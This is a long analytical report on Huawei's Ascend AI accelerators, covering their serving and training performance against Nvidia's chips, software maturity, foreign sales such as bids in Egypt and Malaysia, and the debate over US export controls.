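The chips Huawei sells fall short of its roadmap. Epoch AI gives the 950PR a peak of 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists the card that carries it at 1,560 trillion, with up to 112 gigabytes of memory. In October, Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950, with different core counts, cache sizes and amounts of memory. They explain that only some processors and memory stacks meet the target, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. The variant they tested had 28 cube cores.

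A customer with two variants may therefore have to tune its kernels twice. Shan and Patel also found that the cores fall into two groups that match the chip's two dies, and that each cube core shares resources with a particular pair of vector cores. Programmers need to know such details to get the last few percent of speed.

The most useful speed figures come from DeepSeek's live service. On 1 December 2026, it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on the 950DT, with results from two hours of operation. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, half of users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. This is fast enough for any ordinary use, including coding agents.

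According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), each Ascend chip read 929,600 input tokens per second at full load, but 97.2% of those were already cached from earlier requests, so each chip computed 26,030 new input tokens per second.

Ascend chips compare much less favorably with Nvidia's. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, reports that at 80% load each Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, while a "competing product", which 赵 infers was Nvidia's B200 or GB200, earned 318.1 yuan. If the prices and loads were the same, the Ascend did 37% as much work.

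DeepSeek's figures for its sparse attention kernel, which 赵 also reports, help to explain why. They are in trillions of operations per second.

| Job | Nvidia B200 | Ascend 950 | Ratio | Ascend's share of its own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 1,350 | 425 | 0.31 | 98.5% |
| Writing answers | 1,024 | 372 | 0.36 | 86.1% |

Dividing each Ascend speed by its share of the peak gives the same result, about 432 trillion operations per second. That is roughly what the 950 should manage with 16-bit numbers. The B200's 16-bit peak is about 2,250 trillion, so if its figures are also for 16-bit arithmetic, its kernel reaches 60% of the peak when reading prompts. The gap then splits into hardware and software:

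0.31 ≈ (432 / 2,250) × (0.985 / 0.60) ≈ 0.19 × 1.64

The Ascend chip has about a fifth of the B200's peak speed, but the sparse-attention kernel makes up some of the gap by using the chip more fully. For this kernel, Nvidia has practically no software lead left. However, the estimate depends on the number formats, and sparse attention spends much of its time fetching data, which makes it easier for a chip with a lower peak to reach a high share of that peak. The estimate is also for DeepSeek's own model and a kernel that DeepSeek wrote with Huawei's help.

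The whole service ran at 37% of the Nvidia chip's output, close to the kernel's 31–36%, so the rest of the Ascend stack probably added little delay. By the rule for when leaving CUDA saves money, a buyer free to choose either chip would need the Ascend's cost, including power, to be less than 37% of the Nvidia chip's.

Buyers without that choice may still find it worthwhile. Tom's Hardware cites a price of 111,000 yuan for the 950PR card. At 117.9 yuan an hour, a card would earn back that price in about 39 days, before spending on servers, power and staff. The 950DT has faster memory and probably costs more, but the calculation shows why a large service would accept chips a third as fast.

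MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a far better result a few days later. It says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models do on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But this compares different models. M4 moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives to get around the chip's limited memory, and a model designed for one chip may need less work per token. A fair test would run M4 on the GB300 too.

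### Two hard workloads on one server

DeepSeek and MiniMax can get help from Huawei's engineers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a study by Zheng Yu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is a better guide to everyone else's experience. It describes getting two versions of V4 Flash to run on a single server with 16 Ascend 910 chips.

In the first job, an 8-bit version of V4 Flash, about 300 gigabytes in size, graded 20 language models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts per model. The second job used a model that also handles images. It joined the vision part of an Alibaba model to V4 Flash through a small trained connector and took up 540 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

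Neither job worked until Yu applied twelve patches to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's plug-in for the serving engine vLLM. The image model caused many of the problems. V4 Flash's attention can be split over at most eight chips, so running one copy on all 16 meant cutting the model into two halves that pass data between them, and nobody seems to have tested the plug-in that way. Some chips crashed because they looked for a weight that belonged to the other half. Others reserved too little memory because the plug-in had measured the memory needed to write an answer, not to read a prompt.

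The worst fault corrupted V4's internal data without causing a crash, so the model kept producing text. V4 passes several parallel versions of that data from layer to layer, but the plug-in merged them at the boundary between the two halves and then copied the merged version back. Startup checks missed such faults because they follow a different code path from real requests.

Yu also had to turn off features that speed up serving. Two of them failed with the image model because they were written for plain-text input. One splits each text across chips, and the other combines token routing with the experts' calculations. The image model ran in eager mode, without the compiled graphs that reduce overhead. Speculative decoding worked for the grading model but was off in the safest setup.

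Even then, the service occasionally failed under heavy load. A kernel would try to read memory outside the allowed range, and the program would crash with an error code that gave almost no hint of the cause. Yu added a separate watchdog program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had stopped.

Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, dozens of requests piled up in the queue, more timed out, and each stream ran about five times slower. Zuo's system had handled 96 requests per chip with R1, so the low limit probably came from the software and its settings rather than the processors.

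Both jobs eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 48.0% on MMMU-Pro and 57.8% on MMMU, two tests of answering questions about pictures, matching or beating the reference version. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that most of the cost of using it is engineering effort rather than the price of the chips.

Yu acknowledges most of the study's limits. The study covers one server, one software version (0.13) and a chip that Huawei has since replaced, and its workloads deliberately used the least tested parts of the stack. The speed measurements are rough. Yu also did not run the same jobs on Nvidia's chips, where an unusual image model might have needed patches too. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes an attempt to serve V4 Flash on four of AMD's older MI250 accelerators, where engineers also had to restore correct output before they could work on speed.

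Ordinary text models on newer software seem to give less trouble. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, the official instructions for Ascend, fits the 8-bit model on one eight-chip server and turns on one of the features that Yu had to disable for images. Alauda, a Chinese cloud software company, has tested the model for its customers. Its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* covers 8 to 32 simultaneous requests on 16 chips, which suggests that output no longer collapses above four. The company's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* uses vLLM 0.22.1 and the 2026 release of CANN, but keeps one attention feature off because a bug crashes the service when it writes long answers, so companies still have to know which features to avoid.

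### Adjusting a finished model

Pretraining and post-training make very different demands. Pretraining builds a model from scratch on trillions of tokens. Post-training adjusts a pretrained model with far less data, for example to make it follow instructions or improve it at one subject.

Ascend chips can now post-train some of the largest models. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro, updating all of its parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* describes what appears to be the same project. The team trained the model on operations research, the mathematics of planning things like schedules and deliveries. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, and that of the smaller V4 Flash rose from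 60.5% to 71.8%. A serious error in the backward kernels would probably have prevented these gains.

Performance was respectable after specialists tuned it. The team's tuned version reached about 34% of the chips' peak speed. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3 405B on Nvidia's H100s, but that model is much easier to run efficiently because it doesn't use a mixture of experts or sparse attention. With the open-source settings unchanged, the same work would have needed three times as many chips.

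The reason for caution is that the final stage used only about 10,000 worked examples, whereas DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but were struggling with the far more complex process of training them.

### Training from the beginning

Pretraining is harder mainly because it uses so many chips for so long. If, hypothetically, each chip caused a fault once in five years, a server with 16 chips would stop about every 114 days, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop every 4.4 hours. If reloading the last saved version and redoing lost work took half an hour per stop, the cluster would lose about a tenth of its time. With chips that failed ten times as often, it would spend more time recovering than training. The restarts that Yu could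 tolerate in serving would make pretraining impractical.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but that the company had met persistent technical problems. Even with help from a team of Huawei engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving, and the model came out later than planned. The newspaper cited unnamed people who blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software, but it did not report how much each contributed.

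Other developers say they have pretrained models on Ascend, some before DeepSeek's failure. Huawei reported in April 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips, and a month later that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000. The speech-technology company iFlytek, which American sanctions have barred from buying Nvidia's chips since 2019, says it trains its Spark models on domestic hardware. China Telecom and Zhipu have also announced models trained on Ascend, as has the Shanghai AI Laboratory with Intern Lumina U2.

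| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 135 billion | All |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | May 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion |
| Spark X1.5 | iFlytek | November 2025 | 293 billion | 30 billion |
| TeleChat3 | China Telecom | December 2025 | 105 billion | 4.7 billion |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu | January 2026 | 16 billion | All |
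| Intern Lumina U2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2026 | 16.9 billion | 1.4 billion |

In every case, the evidence comes from the developer, and most developers have a reason to emphasize it because they sell the chips, cannot buy others or answer to the state. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that a smaller Pangu model was derived from one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied this. Still, so many separate claims are unlikely to all be false, and Yu and colleagues described the Intern Lumina port in enough detail for others to check it.

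Pangu Ultra MoE is larger than DeepSeek-R1, so Ascend chips could evidently train a model of that size at about the time DeepSeek failed with them. Huawei knew its own chips and software and could design the model to suit them, while DeepSeek had to fit an existing plan and existing code to hardware it did not control. Together, the two accounts suggest that the obstacle in 2025 was mostly the labour of moving a demanding laboratory's work to Ascend and the instability of large clusters, rather than any operation that the chips could not perform.

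There is no public evidence that any leading Chinese model of late 2026 was pretrained on Ascend. DeepSeek still does most of its training on Nvidia chips, and Moonshot reportedly used Nvidia GB300s for Kimi K3. Shan and Patel argue that Huawei has its Pangu models but no leading lab of its own to prove what its chips can do.

DeepSeek may soon provide that proof. 赵 writes that, according to several sources, DeepSeek will train its next large model on the next generation of Ascend chips. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that the company plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. If each chip drew 600 watts, like the Atlas 350 card, and servers, networks and cooling doubled that, a gigawatt would power about 830,000 chips. That is about half the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2026, so the cluster would take a long time to fill.

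### How much has changed since the complaints of 2024

Developers who used Ascend chips in 2024 complained most about the software. That September, the Financial Times reported that engineers found CANN slow and unstable. When random errors occurred, poor documentation made it hard to find the cause, and customers needed Huawei's staff on site. The intern who called the 910B "a road full of pitfalls" described the same problem.

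Yu's 2026 account resembles the intern's, with unexplained error codes and settings that work together in only one version. But Yu was attempting something more ambitious. The intern was struggling with basic bugs, while Yu got a new mixture-of-experts model with sparse attention and image support running on an old chip within eleven weeks of V4's release, apparently without help from Huawei's engineers.

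The improvement has been uneven.

| Measure | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a famous DeepSeek model ran | 12 days for R1 | None for V4, after months of preparation |
| Correctness when serving | Within 0.73 points of DeepSeek's service, by Huawei's own team | Matched the reference, after twelve patches by an outsider |
| Best attention kernel, share of peak | 86.8% on the 910 | 86.1% to 98.5% on the 950 |
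| Largest outside training job | DeepSeek gave up in mid-2025 | Post-training of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters |
| Labour | Huawei's engineers on site | The same for large laboratories; patches and restarts for others |

Huawei and SiliconFlow began to offer R1 on Ascend chips 12 days after its release on 20 January 2025. Measured this way, the delay for the most important models disappeared in about 15 months. The best kernels hardly improved, because they were already close to the limit in 2025, but more such kernels exist and more people can use them now that DeepSeek and Huawei publish theirs.

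The evidence on training is less certain. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said in 2025 that joint work with Huawei had raised the 910B's training efficiency from about 20% of Nvidia's to nearly 80% within months. Huawei reported raising Pangu Ultra MoE from 18.9% of peak speed to 30%. Yet the open-source settings for V4 Pro began at under 12% a year later. Specialist work brings quick gains, but they don't carry over completely, so each new model seems to start low and then improve, much as AMD's chips do.

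By a rough estimate, Ascend's stack was weeks behind Nvidia's for serving popular models in early 2025 and level with it by late 2026, after adjusting for the chips' different speeds. For unusual models it is perhaps one to three months behind, judging by a single case, Yu's eleven weeks. For pretraining the strongest models it is at least one model generation behind, judging only by the absence of any announcement.

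These estimates could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Companies publish their successes, and DeepSeek's failed training run became known only through a leak, so other failures may have gone unreported. On the other hand, the most detailed complaints concern the 910 and old versions of the software, and no independent team has published a comparable study of the 950. Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better chips, so customers still running the 910 don't get that part.

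## Can Nvidia keep its lead, and would a Chinese stack spread abroad?

By late 2026 Ascend chips could serve a popular model about as efficiently as their hardware allowed. But Nvidia brings out new chips and software every year, so its rivals have to keep catching up.

### How Nvidia moves the target

Nvidia used to release a new generation of data centre GPUs about every two years, but in 2024 Huang announced a yearly schedule. Blackwell Ultra, which includes the GB300, followed in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

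Each generation of Nvidia chips adds features that need new software. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2022, Blackwell added 4-bit formats, and the NVL72 racks linked 72 GPUs instead of eight. Old kernels still run on the new chips but leave much of their speed unused, so a rival that has matched Nvidia's kernels for one generation must write more for the next. In September's test, Google's Ironwood TPU gave better value than Nvidia's eight-GPU servers when every chip used 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia led once its chips could use 4-bit numbers.

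Yearly hardware releases also make it hard for Nvidia to keep its own software tuned. Its racks performed worse per dollar than eight-GPU servers on MiniMax M3, partly because nobody had yet tuned kernels for spreading that model across so many chips. Nvidia usually recovers quickly because many engineers, inside and outside the company, work on its latest hardware.

Huawei also plans a new generation each year. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 should follow in 2028, and each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The 950 appears to peak at about 432 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Two doublings would take the 970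 to about 1,730 trillion, so even with perfect software it would be slower than the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 and which peaks at 2,250 trillion.

Nvidia's engineers also work on open-source programs that the company doesn't own. Their improvements to vLLM in August 2026 helped put the B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and customers got the extra speed by updating a free program.

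DeepSeek tested this advantage in April. AI Proem's *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia* reports that the lab gave Huawei and other Chinese companies early access to V4 but did not share it with American chip makers for tuning. Nvidia's chips still ran the model on the first day, thanks to the developers of vLLM and SGLang, so withholding access hurt AMD more.

Nvidia increasingly sells whole racks, with its own CPUs, switches and networking as well as GPUs. It also supplies Dynamo, which divides the work of serving a model among many GPUs. A company that tunes its service for a 72-GPU rack comes to depend on Nvidia's links between GPUs as well as on CUDA, so replacing the chips would mean replacing the network too.

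Huawei is responding by linking even more chips. Its connection system, UnifiedBus, uses one protocol both inside and between cabinets. In an interview published by Wallstreetcn, Xu said that Nvidia's rack moves 1.8 terabytes per second internally but only 0.2 between racks, while UnifiedBus can carry 0.8 between cabinets. However, the 1.8 figure is for Blackwell racks, and Vera Rubin doubles it to 3.6. Xu also said that Huawei had delivered more than a thousand of its 384-chip systems, which would contain at least 384,000 chips.

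### What Nvidia opens and what it keeps closed

Nvidia has published the source code of its communication library NCCL, its serving engine TensorRT-LLM, Dynamo, and the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. It keeps the rest of the driver closed, along with the core of cuBLAS and cuDNN. Broadly, it opens software that helps people run models across many of its GPUs and closes the GPU routines that make each one fast. Opening code helps rivals a little. AMD, for example, based its communication library on NCCL.

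In December 2025 Nvidia added CUDA Tile, which lets programmers write kernels in Python as operations on tiles of data while the compiler organizes the threads. Developers who like Triton or TileLang now have a similar tool on Nvidia's platform. CUDA Tile may also make it easier to leave that platform later, because a kernel that specifies its tiles is closer to what an Ascend chip needs than one written for threads.

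Nvidia has also opened its hardware in a limited way. NVLink Fusion, a programme announced in May 2025, lets other companies connect their own processors or accelerators to Nvidia's links. Amazon plans to support it in its Trainium4 chip. Nvidia can still sell switches and other parts to a customer that designs its own accelerators.

Huawei has opened more of its technology than Nvidia, as one would expect of the company with the smaller network. Besides CANN, Huawei (2026) offers open access to the UnifiedBus protocol and a reference design for its large systems, and has open-sourced the accompanying system software. Xu said most downloads of the protocol came from Silicon Valley, but downloading a specification doesn't commit anyone to using it, and some of those readers were probably competitors.

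*Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a talk in which Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that CUDA's advantage would shrink because AI changes so fast. He also said that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia. Kernels do lose value when models change. DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example, needed new kernels on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. But most developers write new kernels on the chips they already use, so each change also gives Nvidia a head start. Guo's argument works best for a lab that designs its models on Ascend from the start, and no leading lab is known to do that yet.

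### Selling Ascend abroad

A Chinese stack could spread abroad through Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bruegel's researchers think DeepSeek's popularity could lead users to Huawei's chips, because its models run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's. A foreign buyer of Ascend chips could run DeepSeek's V4 with kernels that DeepSeek and Huawei have already tuned. The buyer's engineers could also look for bugs themselves in CANN's source code.

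The same models also run well on Nvidia's chips, so a company in Brazil or Kenya can adopt DeepSeek without changing its hardware. Chinese models could become popular abroad without spreading Chinese chips. But the models do make Ascend a more realistic choice for buyers who want it for other reasons, especially those who only need to serve one or two well-known models.

Governments are the most likely buyers of that kind. Beijing backs a campaign, led by Huawei, to export Chinese technology, according to The Straits Times. Washington has had a similar programme for American AI technology since July 2025, and the two have already competed in Egypt. Huawei offered to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*). It would supply 1,408 of its top Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips,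 either Ascend 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

The Egyptian order would be tiny, equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia chips by Stan's estimate. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, or about 3,200 a day, so it could fill the order with less than a day's shipments. The order matters because, according to Stan, nobody had confirmed a completed Ascend export by late August, although Huawei had been approaching buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia for more than a year.

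Malaysia is considering a larger purchase. The government was leaning towards Huawei for a 2-billion-ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under its own control, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia would manage it. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* calls this the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones, but Malaysia had announced no supplier by 8 September, according to Wang (2026), *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*.

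Announcements from Malaysia warrant caution. In May 2025 a deputy minister said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day.

The American warning probably had something to do with that. Earlier the same month, the US Commerce Department had warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Malaysia is considering the 910C, so its plan would directly defy that warning, as Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. A telecoms company that depends on American equipment and banks could lose a lot by breaking those rules.

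American policy may, however, push Malaysia toward Huawei's Ascend chips. Since November, most companies have needed a licence to send advanced American chips to Malaysia. If Nvidia's chips become hard to get, Ascend becomes more attractive, even with worse software.

Xu told reporters in September that Huawei had no plan for a full push abroad because Ascend was far from meeting demand in China. He said the company had tested and supplied very small numbers of chips in a few countries that badly needed them. It would put Chinese customers first and otherwise serve foreign buyers who could not get chips elsewhere or insisted on an alternative. Xu also said that foreign customers choose Huawei for geopolitical reasons and to have more than one supplier, and conceded that Ascend still lags its competitors.

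Huawei's chips are in short supply. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, and Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, The Straits Times reports. The increase matters much more abroad than in China, because buyers abroad are freer to choose Nvidia. Going by DeepSeek's figures, a 950DT must cost less than 37% as much as an Nvidia chip to do the same work for less money. If its price was right at that threshold before the increase, the same work would now cost 1.6 times as much as on Nvidia's chip.

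The evidence suggests that the Chinese stack will win a small number of politically motivated sales abroad over the next few years. Most earlier state-backed platforms also stayed largely at home. The main difference is that the United States now restricts sales of Nvidia's chips in some foreign markets, where it did not restrict Windows or Android phones.

### Do export controls create a rival platform?

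Huang's case for selling to China is that developers write for the chips they can get. If Chinese laboratories cannot get Nvidia's, they will write for Huawei's Ascend chips, publish their models and kernels, and help Huawei build a platform that could later compete abroad. AI Proem recounts an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which Huang warned that shutting Nvidia out could create two ecosystems. In a written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. He also wrote that Americans should get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else, so he is arguing for selling China somewhat older chips.

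The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, took the opposite view, saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, treats preserving the American lead in AI as critical. Supporters of the controls generally reply to Huang that Beijing intended to replace Nvidia whatever Washington did, and that computing power limits Chinese AI, which software habits cannot supply.

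History supports the first reply. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and published targets for making its own chips in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before American sanctions on the company and four years before the general controls on AI chips. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it.

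Despite those intentions, Nvidia still had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, by Huang's account, even though Chinese companies could already buy Ascend. Large Ascend purchases came only after Washington restricted Nvidia's chips and Beijing began to discourage their use. Huawei's own statements also support Huang. At the company's 2025 conference, Xu said export controls had forced it to build its own supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. A year later, Xu said China could not go on being offered a chip one day and refused it the next.

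That last remark also weakens Huang's proposed solution. If unreliable supply made China determined to have its own chips, letting Nvidia sell there again might not change its mind, because Washington could reverse the decision. China's refusal of the H200 fits this. ABC News reports that Beijing had already turned to domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell the H200. Even if Huang is right about how the rival platform arose, it may be too late for sales to stop it.

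The computing-power argument is strong for now. Even DeepSeek's nearly perfect sparse-attention kernel runs only about a third as fast on the Ascend 950 as on a B200, and Moonshot expects much longer gaps between models if it loses its overseas Nvidia chips.

The totals differ even more. If all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 were 910Cs, its most powerful by the American measure, TPP, it shipped about 3.4 billion TPP per quarter. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. If it sold one B200's worth of computing for every $50,000 of that revenue, an invented but plausible price that includes networking, it shipped about 77 billion TPP. Huawei's output would then be about 4% of Nvidia's, or 9% if the assumed price were doubled. With output that small, Huawei could not supply much of the world, however good its software.

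However, this evidence mainly concerns American controls on chip-making equipment, which limit how many chips SMIC can make for Huawei. The controls on Nvidia's finished chips reduce the computing power available to Chinese laboratories, but they also lead customers who would have bought from Nvidia to buy from Huawei instead. A government could keep the equipment controls and relax those on chips, which is roughly what Washington did with the H200.

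AI Proem argues that the two positions are compatible, since controls can be necessary for national security and still encourage a rival stack. The remaining dispute is about timing. If the next two or three years matter most, withholding computing power is worth more. Any harm to the United States from a rival platform would come later, because a platform takes a decade or more to build, as CUDA did.

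Huang's warning would look exaggerated if Ascend still had few users outside China even after Huawei could make enough chips, or if Chinese laboratories returned to Nvidia as soon as both governments let them. The controls would look less useful if a Chinese laboratory trained one of the world's best models entirely on Ascend without a long delay, or if Huawei's exports began to replace Nvidia's sales in other countries. As of December 2026, none of these has happened.

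### How forecasts have fared

People have predicted the end of CUDA's dominance for years.

| Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis: PyTorch 2.0 and Triton are breaking CUDA's monopoly | The tools spread, but Nvidia kept its lead |
| December 2023 | Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive: CUDA's advantage is "shallow and small" | Intel missed its sales target for AI chips in 2024 |
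| September 2025 | Huawei: the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 | 950 chips in use; first 960 moved forward |
| 2026 | Bernstein: Nvidia's share in China will fall to about 8% this year | 34% in the first half, by IDC's count |
| September 2026 | Xu: developers will train many models on 950DT systems from 2027 | Too early to tell |
| September 2026 | Xu: the world's supply of AI chips will match demand in about 2029, and China's somewhat later | Too early to tell |
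| October 2026 | Shan and Patel: DeepSeek will mainly use Huawei's stack in 2028 or even 2027 | Too early to tell |

Patel was right about the tools in 2023. PyTorch's compiler now generates most of its GPU kernels in Triton, and developers seldom need to write CUDA. But he underestimated how much work remained below those tools when he predicted that they would break Nvidia's hold. In 2026, AMD's engineers still needed weeks to write fast kernels for a new DeepSeek model.

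Huawei has so far kept to the schedule reported in China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap* (2025), and the 960DT is now due about three quarters earlier than planned. But in September 2026 Xu said that only a modest number of 950PRs had reached the market and that large deliveries of 950DT systems would begin around the end of the year.

Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share of China's chip market will fall to 8% for the year will almost certainly prove too low by IDC's figures. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the roughly 2 million chips sold there in the first half. Even if it shipped none in the second half, the market would have to reach 8.5 million chips for the year to bring its share down to 8%. Bernstein may be counting revenue or official sales, in which case its forecast could still turn out right, but disagreement over current figures makes forecasts about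 China's chip market hard to check.

Shan and Patel's forecast is easier to check because it concerns one company, but it depends on what "primarily" means. The forecast looks likely to hold for serving models. DeepSeek already serves V4.1 Flash on 950DTs and plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. By DeepSeek's own figures, those would do the work of about 59,000 of the Nvidia chips it compared them with. The order is feasible, since it would take about a tenth of the Ascend chips that Huawei planned to make in 2026.

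For training, 2027 looks optimistic. DeepSeek tried and failed to train on Ascend in 2025, and it still trains mostly on Nvidia's chips. It reportedly plans to train its next large model on Ascend, which may be a good test. Shan and Patel also base their forecast partly on pressure to build a fully domestic ecosystem. If DeepSeek switches because of that pressure, the forecast could come true even if CUDA remains the better platform.
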